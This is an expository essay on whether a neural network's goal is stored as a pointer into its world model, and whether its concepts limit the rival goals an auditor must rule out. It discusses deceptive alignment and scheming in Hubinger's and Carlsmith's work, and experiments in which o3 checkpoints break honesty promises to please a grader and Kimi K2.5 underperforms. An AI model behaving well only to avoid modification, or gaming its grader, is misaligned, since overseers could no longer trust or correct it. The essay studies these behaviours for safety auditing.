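# Learned goals as pointers into a network's world model, and whether its concepts limit which goals it can have

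## Background: goals, world models and the argument to be tested

A neural network that acts, for example by playing a video game or working through a software task, often behaves as if it had a goal. Here, a network's goal means whatever its choices are organised to bring about. That may be what its developers trained it for, or something else that happened to earn the same score in training. Many networks also appear to contain a world model, a part of their learned structure that represents states of the world and how they change. On one view, a network does not need to store a full description of its goal, because it can store a pointer, meaning a reference to something the world model already represents or can compute. If so, a list of a network's concepts might also be a list of the goals it could have, which people could search for goals they had not intended.

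### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each layer turns what it receives into something more abstract. In a network for images, for example, early layers may detect edges and later ones faces (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons. They store what the network has learned and do not change once training stops. The activations are the values the neurons take for a particular input, so they change from one photograph to the next.

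Training sets the weights by gradient descent. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Every weight then takes a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the loss has a slope of 3 at a weight of 2.0, a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.7. Training repeatedly updates all the weights this way, using fresh examples. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for training agents, a reward for good outcomes replaces the loss, and the updates make well-rewarded actions more likely.

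Large models are trained in stages. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples gives a network broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues from the pre-trained weights, using a narrower set of examples (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions radiological images) or rewards for preferred answers. Nobody writes a goal into the network at any stage. The loss and the reward depend on outputs, so two sets of weights that produce the same outputs in training get the same score, even if their internal computations differ.

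A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. In general, picking one item from N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand items and 20 for a million. Bits also measure the length of a description in an agreed code. At eight bits per character, a 500-character paragraph takes 4,000 bits. Bits can measure evidence too, since a test that rules out half of the remaining candidates supplies one bit. Ten such tests would be enough to find the right goal among 1,024, provided that someone already had the list of candidates.

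### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (first posted in 2021, published in 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent whose only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. Training covered 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but the intended goal didn't.

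The raw scores are less dramatic than the videos, because an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it quite often. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and the small gap may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the original effect and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal.

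"Go right" is itself a guess about the agent's goal. In training, the coin, the right-hand end and the wall were all in the same place, so reaching any of them would have earned full reward. Langosco and colleagues separated the wall from the right-hand end by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, which is evidence against the wall being its goal. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two parts of one trained system had learned to favour different things. The test also doesn't rule out "get as far as possible from the starting point", which would produce the same run in any level that begins on the left. Rival goals are goals that would all have produced the behaviour seen in training and testing, so the list of them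 depends on which tests people have thought to run.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a condition under which a wrong goal can survive training. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal scores clearly below the best possible on the right goal. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best achievable. If distinguishing levels make up no more than a fraction ε of training, some policy meets this standard and still pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment. With ε at 0.01, the limit is one level in a hundred. They prove that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. They propose using an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best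 achievable reward. In the ideal case this provably works, but only for levels the adversary can produce.

Two theoretical results suggest that observing an agent for longer would not, in general, settle the matter. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent is optimal, that the observer can see the utility it maximises, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed. Even then, the agent's observed behaviour only partly determines what it will do in other environments. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Two different causal models of the disease fit every observation equally well, but they lead to opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug.

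In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent plans well. An agent that runs past a coin may be planning well to reach the right-hand end, or planning badly to reach the coin. They prove that behaviour cannot be split uniquely into a planner and a goal. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. Inferring the goal requires a further assumption about the agent that its behaviour does not provide.

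The same ambiguity appears in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. This could reflect a weak second goal or plain distraction, and we can't tell which from the moves alone. Arghal and colleagues also raise a more worrying case, in which a system with the wrong goal might behave well in tests because good behaviour serves that goal. They conclude that attributing goals requires looking at a network's internal representations as well as its actions.

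### What counts as a world model

Researchers use "world model" loosely, and good performance does not prove that a network has one. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and few people would say it had a model of the game. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives this example and sets out testable criteria for a world model.

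Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. Let w be the actual state of the living room, α the camera that turns the room into an input, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. Let φ be the simplification that reduces the room to the robot's position on a floor plan, and let g be a way of reading a position off the activations. The activations contain a world model if

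g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

at least to a good approximation, so that reading the network gives the same answer as looking at the room. Both g and φ have to be simple, and g is often just a linear function. Without that restriction the definition would be empty, since a complicated enough g could do all the work itself.

Three further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model is *learned* if no equally simple readout recovers it from the raw input. Counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of some geography, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't prove that the network computed it. The model is *emergent* if no equally simple readout recovers it from the output, which means the task did not directly require it. It is *causal* if changing it changes the output in the way the model predicts. Li and colleagues point to a network trained to predict the next character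 of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. Researchers could make the network write negative or positive text by fixing that neuron at different values. For questions about goals, the causal condition seems the most important, because a representation that has no effect on the network's choices can't organise them.

These criteria cover states of the world but not the effects of actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in a finite, fully observed environment, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another can be estimated from its policy (its rule for choosing actions). The error is at most √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))), where P is the true probability, n is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle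 and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11. The theorem shows that the policy encodes this information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan.

### Confirming a goal by elimination

A network's good behaviour is compatible with the goal its developers intended and with rival goals. To establish that the network has the intended goal, an auditor can rule out the rivals, by further tests or by looking inside the network, until one goal remains. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, divides this kind of inference into two steps, listing the possibilities and then using evidence to eliminate them. In one of McCoy's examples, Einstein arrived at his equations of gravity by eliminating all but one of a set of candidates, using requirements such as conservation of energy and momentum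 and agreement with Newton's theory where it works. This method finds the truth only if the original list includes it, and McCoy argues that defenders of the method have never properly justified that first step.

How serious this is depends on where the list comes from. Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The observer doesn't know what was bought, but the prices and the total leave only six combinations, from no oranges to five, and a look or two into the bag would show which is right. By contrast, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many.

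Scientific theories may be more like the curves. The physicist Pierre Duhem objected that refuting the particle theory of light would not establish the wave theory, since light might be something nobody had yet imagined. Stanford has argued that scientists probably do overlook serious alternatives. Ruhmkorff, in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, replies that Stanford gives no good evidence that the theories accepted today have such alternatives. Overlooking one of the goals a network might have could be a serious mistake, because it might be the goal that makes behaving well under test worthwhile for the network.

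If a network's goal can only refer to things the network represents, its concepts limit what that goal could be. Examining those concepts might therefore rule out goals that seem possible from outside the network.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, that hope comes to this:

1. The network stores its goal as a pointer into its world model. It does not store a standalone specification, a full description of the goal kept separately.
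2. The pointer is short, in the sense that it takes few bits to write down.
3. The pointer has a definite content: following it settles which outcomes the goal ranks above which others.
4. A feature dictionary, a list of the properties that the network's activations represent, includes everything the pointer could refer to.
5. Few goals can be built from the entries in that list.

Therefore the rival goals form a list that people can search.

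## Storing a goal in full or as a pointer

As long as its world model stays the same, an agent could behave identically with a pointer or a standalone specification, but the two lead to different behavior when the world model changes.

### The two forms and a test between them

Write U(x) for how highly an agent ranks an outcome x. Its world model M has many concepts, and M(c, x) is how strongly M represents x as an instance of concept c, such as "the agent has a coin". With a standalone specification,

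U(x) = s(x)

where s is a separate part of the network with its own weights. With a pointer,

U(x) = M(p, x)

where p only picks out one of the concepts in M. If further learning turns M into a better world model M′, an agent with a standalone specification still ranks outcomes by s(x), but an agent with a pointer now ranks them by M′(p, x). The test is therefore to improve or edit the concept, change nothing else, and see whether the goal changes with it.

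Suppose two agents collect gold coins and both mistake yellow washers for coins. One has a built-in detector for round yellow things, and the other has a pointer to its world model's concept of a coin. Both world models then learn that washers have a hole and coins don't. The pointer agent stops collecting washers, but the detector agent keeps collecting them even though its world model now correctly represents them as washers.

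The test is harder to run on a real network, because both agents also use the world model to plan. If an edit made them represent a door as locked, both would take another route without having a new goal. The edit has to change what the agents count as a coin without changing how they represent where things are or how to reach them. It also helps to check what an agent represents when it acts, since an agent with a faulty map can head for the right goal and miss it. In their maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small networks that read information from another network's activations, to decode GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of the maze. They could then judge its moves against that map as well as against the real maze.

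A built-in detector may also share early layers with the world model. Editing those layers would change both, so the goal would seem to follow the world model even though it contained no pointer. An edit is most informative when it concerns something a simple detector couldn't use, such as a fact the network learned from text.

### How a pointer could replace a coin detector

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) describes how training might turn a detector agent into a pointer agent. He divides a network into a world model, an optimiser that works out how to achieve things, and an objective for it to achieve. He claims only that this picture is concrete enough to reason with, not that real networks divide this neatly.

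Hubinger's example is an agent like the one in CoinRun. Early in training, the agent picks up rough stand-ins for whatever earns reward, which he calls proxies. One is a coin detector connected to the agent's actions. It makes mistakes, but they matter little at this stage. Meanwhile the world model improves, and Hubinger expects it eventually to represent coins more accurately than the detector does, a gap he calls an overhang. He argues that finding something that correlates with reward is fairly easy, and that the hard part of a difficult task is understanding the world well enough to act.

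Now suppose training includes objects that fool the detector, so that its mistakes reduce reward. Gradient descent could correct the detector one mistake at a time, with smaller and smaller gains, or it could connect the choice of actions to the world model's concept of a coin, which already classifies these objects correctly. Hubinger expects this connection to form gradually. A weak connection earns slightly more reward, so training strengthens it, and the old detector loses its influence. From then on, anything the world model learns about coins also improves the goal.

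All this depends on situations that expose the detector's mistakes, because without them gradient descent would not favor the new connection. Hubinger assumes that training is varied and difficult enough to include such situations.

Robert Kirk, in a comment on Hubinger's talk, doubted that there would be an overhang. He argued that a world model would come to represent such targets mainly because the network was already using them as targets. The goal and the concept would then improve together in shared representations, with nothing left to swap. This seems plausible for an agent that learns everything from reward, but less so for a network pre-trained on text, which learns a lot about coins by predicting sentences about them before anyone rewards it for collecting them.

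Hubinger describes the swap for a pointer as a possibility, but he thinks a different change would be easier for gradient descent. Gradient descent could keep the faulty detector and make the agent care over the long term about whatever the detector detects. If the agent understood its training well enough, it would then behave as its developers intended, because misbehaving would lead training to change its goal. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment and considers it the most likely result.

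### The 2019 paper behind the example

The idea goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). The paper distinguishes two ways a training objective can get into a network, a distinction it credits to safety researcher Paul Christiano. In internalisation, training adjusts the network's own objective until it matches the training objective. In modelling, information about the training objective enters the world model, perhaps through the network's inputs, and the network's own objective may not change.

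Modelling can lead to two very different networks. Training may modify the network's objective to "point to" the information in the world model, which the paper calls corrigible alignment. Or the network may use that information only to protect some other objective, which it calls deceptive alignment.

The paper's case for modelling rests on description length. An internalised objective has to be stored in full in the weights, whereas a network that models the objective can leave parts of it out and infer them from its surroundings each time it runs. Evolution, for example, would have had to give early humans an inborn model of DNA for them to care directly about spreading their genes, because nothing in their experience revealed that DNA existed. Caring about food or pain takes a much shorter description, since both relate directly to sensory input.

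However, inferring an objective takes computation, so a penalty on slow computation would favour storing the objective in full. The paper leaves open how large this penalty would be. A pointer also can't form until the world model represents the training objective. By then, a network with long-term goals of its own may already be behaving well for strategic reasons, in which case a pointer would earn it little or no extra reward.

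### Addresses, descriptions and the duckling

In the coin example, Hubinger moves between a pointer to actual coins and a pointer to whatever the training process is meant to get the agent to do. A pointer to coins is an address, since it picks out a concept directly. "Whatever this person wants" is a description, which the network has to resolve at run time using its world model and current inputs. Suppose a person who has wanted coins starts to want gems. An agent with an address for coins keeps collecting coins, while an agent with the description switches to gems, even though its concepts of coins and gems haven't changed.

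A description can pick out the wrong object. Hubinger imagines a duckling that has to care about its mother and does so by following the first thing it sees. This rule is short and usually works, but a duckling that hatches in front of a human will follow the human. It will keep doing so even if it later learns which animal is its mother, because its goal never referred to her.

The same thing could happen with "what the developers want". Hubinger suggests that an agent might refer, for example, to whatever is encoded in a certain computer, whatever the human in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. These could all lead to the same behaviour in most of training, and training would correct a wrong choice only in situations where they lead to different behaviour. He therefore expects training to need many steps to get such a description right.

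The duckling also shows how the editing test can mislead. Improving its concept of its mother would not change whom it follows, which looks like evidence that its goal is stored in full. But editing its memory of what it saw first would change whom it follows, revealing that the goal is a pointer. So when an edit has no effect, the experimenter may have edited the wrong concept.

Hubinger has proposed a version of the test for descriptions that needs no access to the network's internals. During training, the agent's observations include its latest reward. After training, the experimenter displays a different reward. An agent that has stored the old objective should behave as before, while an agent whose goal is "whatever the display rewards" should switch to the new one.

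### Editing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a test of this kind on large language models. They looked for the description "whatever the grader rewards", where the grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers about what the grader prefers. The documents didn't show any model acting on these preferences, so the fine-tuned models had no behaviour to imitate.

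In early trials, the documents covered only one party's preferences, and the results were ambiguous. The researchers had trained one test model, a version of gpt-oss-120b, to please OpenAI's leadership. After they fine-tuned it on documents about an EU law requiring a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Because of it, behaviour can follow an edited belief about one party even when the goal refers to another.

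One method sets a grader's preferences against those of users. In the documents for one copy of a model, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The documents for another copy reverse these preferences. If the two copies write comprehensions at rates R₁ and R₂, then R₁ − R₂ measures how far the model sides with the grader. On short Python tasks, this method correctly identified which party each test model had learned to please.

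They then examined checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to finish the job. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing and a leadership that prefers honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, the researchers mostly use log-odds, ln(R/(1−R)), where R is the rate. On that scale the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

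The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before any documents, so the main effect was that believing in a grader that rewards honesty made the model much more honest. We would expect this from a description pointer but not from a fixed preference for finishing tasks. In coding-style tests across 14 evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run, while gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little.

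Even so, pleasing the grader may not be these checkpoints' ultimate goal. A model with some other long-term goal could please the grader to avoid modification, and it would respond to the documents in the same way. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, acknowledges this but considers it likelier that current models please the grader for its own sake. It suggests editing a different belief, about whether graders can affect the model's ability to achieve its long-term goal.

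The follow-up also describes problems with the editing method. The researchers never broadly compared the fine-tuned copies with the original models on unrelated tasks, so the documents may have changed other things too. Some models could answer direct questions about the grader's preferences but didn't use the information while coding, so a small gap might only reflect poor recall. Edits can also produce the wrong belief. The team tried to teach the language model Kimi K2.5 that a high benchmark score would cause its knowledge to be removed. It sometimes reasoned that this had already happened and that it couldn't do well, so it underperformed.

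### Kirk and Hubinger on what there is to point at

Kirk's main disagreement with Hubinger was about how much complexity a pointer adds. Hubinger argues that a network needs roughly the same world model and optimiser whether it stores the training objective in full, points to it, or only pursues it deceptively, so the difference in complexity lies in the objective. Writing out the training objective takes the most space, and pointing to it takes less. A deceptive network needs only some simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever.

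Kirk answered that a deceptive network can't do well in training without representing what training rewards. If it does represent this, a network with the intended goal could have the same representation and use it as its objective by referring to it. That reference might be as simple as the deceptive network's reference to coins.

Hubinger replies that the deceptive network can start from its simple goal, infer that it should do well in training, work out what training rewards, and act on the answer. It can do all of this in its activations, without a representation of the training objective stored in its weights for a goal to point to.

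Kirk pointed out that a goal could instead refer to the output of the procedure that works out the training objective. This would identify the objective by how it is derived, whereas his first proposal identified it by its location. If the deceptive network can reliably run that procedure, so can a network that pursues the objective for its own sake. Kirk also thought that deriving the objective again at every decision would need extra machinery, which might cancel out any saving from using a pointer. Hubinger replied that it needs only general planning ability and knowledge of the world, which every capable network must have anyway.

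After talking to Hubinger, Kirk reported that he now agreed for one particular case, in which training ends up with the simplest network that does well, whatever route training takes. The world model in this case is extremely compact, possibly just a model of physics, and the optimiser works out everything else at run time. Hubinger argued that under those conditions a network with the intended goal would have to encode the training objective in full.

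One possible explanation is that a network could use a model of physics to compute countless things, so something has to single out the training objective. A deceptive network's long-term goal does this indirectly, because planning for that goal leads the network to work out what training rewards. A network without such a goal would need an instruction to work this out stored in its weights. Kirk's suggestion of pointing to the procedure's output therefore works only if that instruction takes much less space than the objective itself, and Hubinger's conclusion rests on the assumption that it doesn't.

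It also assumes that training favours simplicity and hardly penalises extra computation. Hubinger accepts that deceptive networks need more computation, since they have to reason their way to good behaviour. He expects this to matter little, because developers keep building larger models that can do more computation.

The compact world model doesn't describe today's language models well, since they store a great many facts in their weights, and the experiments on o3 added more. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which weakening the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A goal can refer to a representation that recurs across inputs, even if the network computes its value afresh each time. Kirk's original point seems right for networks like these. If Hubinger's case did arise, it would also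 make a network's concepts harder to list, because a concept that the network constructs only when needed would be absent from activations recorded at other times.

### Is there a goal slot?

Both sides of this exchange assume that a network holds its objective in one place, where training could replace it without changing the rest of the network. Joe Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, calls this supposed place a goal slot and the rest of the network a goal-pursuing engine.

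Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the idea of a separate goal slot in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In their view, a network learns many heuristics that become active in different contexts, and "goal" is a word people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. They argue that a separate slot would be inefficient, because an engine that could serve any goal has to retain information its present goal doesn't require and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. They note that training a whole network for one task generally works better in practice than assembling it from reusable parts.

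Belrose and Pope also argue that an objective inside a system need not be the system's goal. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. The classifier looks like an inner objective, but the planner's behavior also depends on which plans the language model tends to generate. If N is very large, they expect plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, rather than clever schemes for preventing lawsuits. This is a good reason not to infer a network's goal from a component that looks like a goal.

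The argument about resources is less convincing for general-purpose systems. Carlsmith points out that people can take on almost any task described to them, even one they have never tried, and that AI systems with similar abilities would need a similarly reusable capacity for planning. That suggests something like a slot for the current task, but it doesn't show that a network's longer-term goals are stored in one.

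Carlsmith contrasts clean goal-directedness, in which goals and abilities are separate, with a messy kind that emerges from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires. He treats this as a spectrum and puts humans somewhere in the middle. For example, someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and an experienced bond trader may do better by following rules of thumb than by reasoning about every trade. Explicit reasoning is more useful in varied environments, and heuristics help when a system must act quickly in familiar ones, so even very capable systems will probably keep some of both.

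If goals and abilities are mixed together, redirecting a network may take more than a small change. Carlsmith imagines an animal lover who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. This worker would probably do the job less well than an equally able person who enjoyed it, because his compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. Similarly, connecting a network to a better concept of coins might help little at first if its skills had developed around the old detector. Hubinger's swap would then be slower and less likely under gradient descent than his three-part picture suggests.

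*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that falls between the two extremes. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network seemed to have at least two goals and to choose between them based partly on the layout of the maze.

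The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network (grids of activations laid out like the maze) tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

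These edits changed where the network represented the cheese as being, not what it counted as cheese, so they can't show whether the goal was a pointer or a built-in detector. They do show that the goal wasn't stored in one place. Mini and colleagues measured success by the average probability of the steps leading to a target square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network had other cheese-tracking circuits that the researchers hadn't found.

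Part of the pointer view still holds if a goal is spread over many habits. A habit such as "when cheese is close, go towards it" still refers to cheese, and an edit to a shared concept of cheese would affect every habit that uses it. The network would then have many small pointers instead of the single one Hubinger imagines. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same language model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

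But besides the habits' pointers, the goal would also depend on when each habit becomes active and which one prevails when they conflict, and the network need not represent either. Some habits may not refer to a concept at all. In the maze network, a tendency to move up and to the right could be built into the connections that choose the next move, without any representation of the corner. A search through that network's concepts might then miss the corner, although it would find the cheese.

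## How many bits a pointer needs, and what a limit on them rules out

Whether a network has one pointer or many small ones, each takes up some room in the weights. Even if there is little room to spare, a network that stores its goal as a pointer can have a complex goal. The goal would have to be simple if the weights had to hold a standalone specification of it. This difference follows from a standard result about description length.

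### Complexity, and complexity given something else

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity, because a very short program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list prints them. Complexity depends less on an object's size than on its regularity. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) points out that "one billion" is much quicker to write than most other numbers of about the same size.

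Conditional complexity, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) gives the formal definition. The second edition of a textbook might take millions of bits to describe from scratch, but only a few thousand to describe to someone who has the first edition, because a list of corrections would be enough. Similarly, a pointer describes a goal to something that already has the world model.

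Both definitions assume that programs are self-delimiting, so a computer reading one from left to right can detect where it ends. One such program can therefore follow another without a separator.

### The chain rule

Let W be the world model, written out as a string of bits. Let g be the content of the goal, written out as a table that ranks some large but finite set of outcomes. The chain rule is

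K(W, g) = K(W) + K(g | W*) + O(1)

K(W, g) is the length of the shortest program that prints both the world model W and the goal g. W* is the shortest program that prints W alone, and K(W) is its length. K(g | W*) is the number of further bits needed to produce g given W*. O(1) is an error of at most some fixed number of bits, which depends on the programming language but not on W or g.

One half of the rule is easy to see. Joining W* to the shortest program that produces g from it, with a fixed instruction to run one after the other, gives a program that prints both W and g. So K(W, g) can't exceed the right-hand side by more than a constant. It is harder to show that no program for the pair can be shorter than the right-hand side by more than a constant.

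Using W* instead of W makes a practical difference here. W* determines both W and K(W), the length of W*, which can't be computed from W in general. Bauwens and Shen (2011) recount in *An additivity theorem for plain Kolmogorov complexity* that Kolmogorov and Levin first proved a version for ordinary programs, which don't mark where they end. Its error can grow with the logarithm of the length of the strings. For a world model of a trillion bits, that logarithm is about 40, more than many pointers would need in total. Levin later found the version with a constant error, using self-delimiting programs.

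### Few goals, each potentially intricate

Suppose the goal is a pointer of b bits. Anything that has the world model and the pointer can work out the goal by following the pointer, so K(g | W*) is at most b plus a constant, the length of a fixed instruction for following pointers. A program that prints both W and g also needs only a small change to print g alone. Together with the chain rule, this gives

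K(g) ≤ K(W) + b + O(1)

A limit of b bits on the pointer therefore still allows the goal's content to be as complex as the whole world model, and slightly more. Nobody can compute the world model's complexity, K(W), exactly, but the size of the weights file is an upper bound. For a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters, that is 16 trillion bits.

Some goals could come close to this ceiling with a very short pointer. For example, a network might rank outcomes by how probable its world model makes them. Specifying this rule takes few bits, but the full ranking depends on everything the model implies about what is likely, so it could be nearly as complex as the model. A pointer to one concept, such as honesty, draws on much less of the world model. The concept would be far simpler than the world model but still far more complex than the pointer.

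The limit on the number of goals is much tighter. There is one string of zero bits, there are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on up to 2^b strings of b bits:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^b = 2^(b+1) − 1

With a given world model, each pointer specifies at most one goal, so at most 2^(b+1) − 1 goals have pointers of b bits or fewer. For b = 3, that is 15 goals. If the pointers must be self-delimiting, the limit falls to 2^b, or 8 goals. This follows from the Kraft inequality, which Grünwald and Vitányi present as a basic fact about such codes. If the code words have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, the sum 2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … can't exceed 1.

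The same count applies to standalone specifications of b bits or fewer, but they differ from pointers in the kind of goal they can express. Twenty-five bits is about three characters of text, so a standalone specification of that length can express only something trivial. A 25-bit pointer can pick out any one of tens of millions of goals, each of which can be as detailed as the network's understanding of the thing it refers to. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the general point with a source that sends one of two messages. Choosing between them conveys at most one bit, even if both messages are enormously complex. One bit is enough to select which of two novels to print if the printer already has both on file.

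If a network keeps its concepts in a numbered list, pointing to one of 34 million concepts takes about 25 bits (log₂ 34,000,000 is 25.02, so addresses of equal length would need 26). Doubling the number of concepts adds only one bit. A goal built from several concepts needs an address for each, plus some bits to encode how they combine.

Suppose an auditor somehow knew that a network had only 25 bits available for its goal. The auditor could rule out nearly all imaginable goals, but could not dismiss any particular rival goal for being too elaborate. "Protect the reputation of this company" would take as few bits as "collect coins" if the network already had both concepts. The auditor also could not list the remaining goals from the number 25 alone, because the goal that a string of bits specifies depends on the network's world model.

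The count also applies only to one world model at one time, because the content of a description such as "whatever the grader rewards" can change while the pointer's bits stay the same.

### Two estimates of the cost

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which also discusses goal slots, is about AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. He calls them schemers, and they overlap closely with what Hubinger calls deceptively aligned networks. He gives a rough numerical estimate of how much room a schemer would save by having a simpler goal than something like honesty or helpfulness.

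His first estimate concerns the cost of representing a concept from scratch. He imagines a network with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of them go to representing concepts as complex as honesty. He also assumes that the network knows at least 10,000 such concepts, which seems cautious given that a large English dictionary has about 500,000 words. Then

(1,000,000,000,000 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 1,000,000

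so honesty takes at most about a million parameters. If the simplest deceptive goal took just one parameter, leaving honesty out would save 999,999, or about a millionth of the network.

The million is an average. Honesty could take up more space if other concepts take up less, and networks probably don't set aside separate parameters for each concept. But the estimate has room for error, because even at a hundred times the average, honesty would take up only a ten-thousandth of the network.

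More importantly, Carlsmith holds, as Kirk did, that a deceptive network needs the concept too. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of extra bits needed to use the concept as a goal, which is K(g | W*) in the notation above, not K(g).

Carlsmith's second estimate is of how many extra parameters a network needs to point at a well-behaved goal rather than a deceptive one. He supposes that the world model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, that could in principle serve as goals. Giving each concept its own 50-bit string would tell them apart, so a reasonably efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. He then assumes that the simplest goal of a well-behaved network has a pointer of roughly average length, and that each bit takes one parameter. Pointing at that goal then takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest deceptive goal, or one twenty-billionth of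 the network.

The figure of 2⁵⁰ is deliberately generous. It is about a thousand times the number of parameters, so the network could not store most of these concepts separately and would have to compute them from others. Carlsmith says the precise number hardly matters. This is because a pointer's length depends on the logarithm of the number of concepts, so cutting the vocabulary from 2⁵⁰ concepts to about 34 million only halves the length, from 50 bits to 25. The assumption that the intended goal has a pointer of average length matters more.

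### Complex concepts might have longer addresses

A network might store its concepts so that the complicated ones are also harder to refer to. Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary database that lists concepts in order of size. "Pleasure" takes 23 parameters to represent and is the 15th entry. "Wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things, takes 10,000 parameters and is entry 125,355, so a pointer to it has to contain a larger number.

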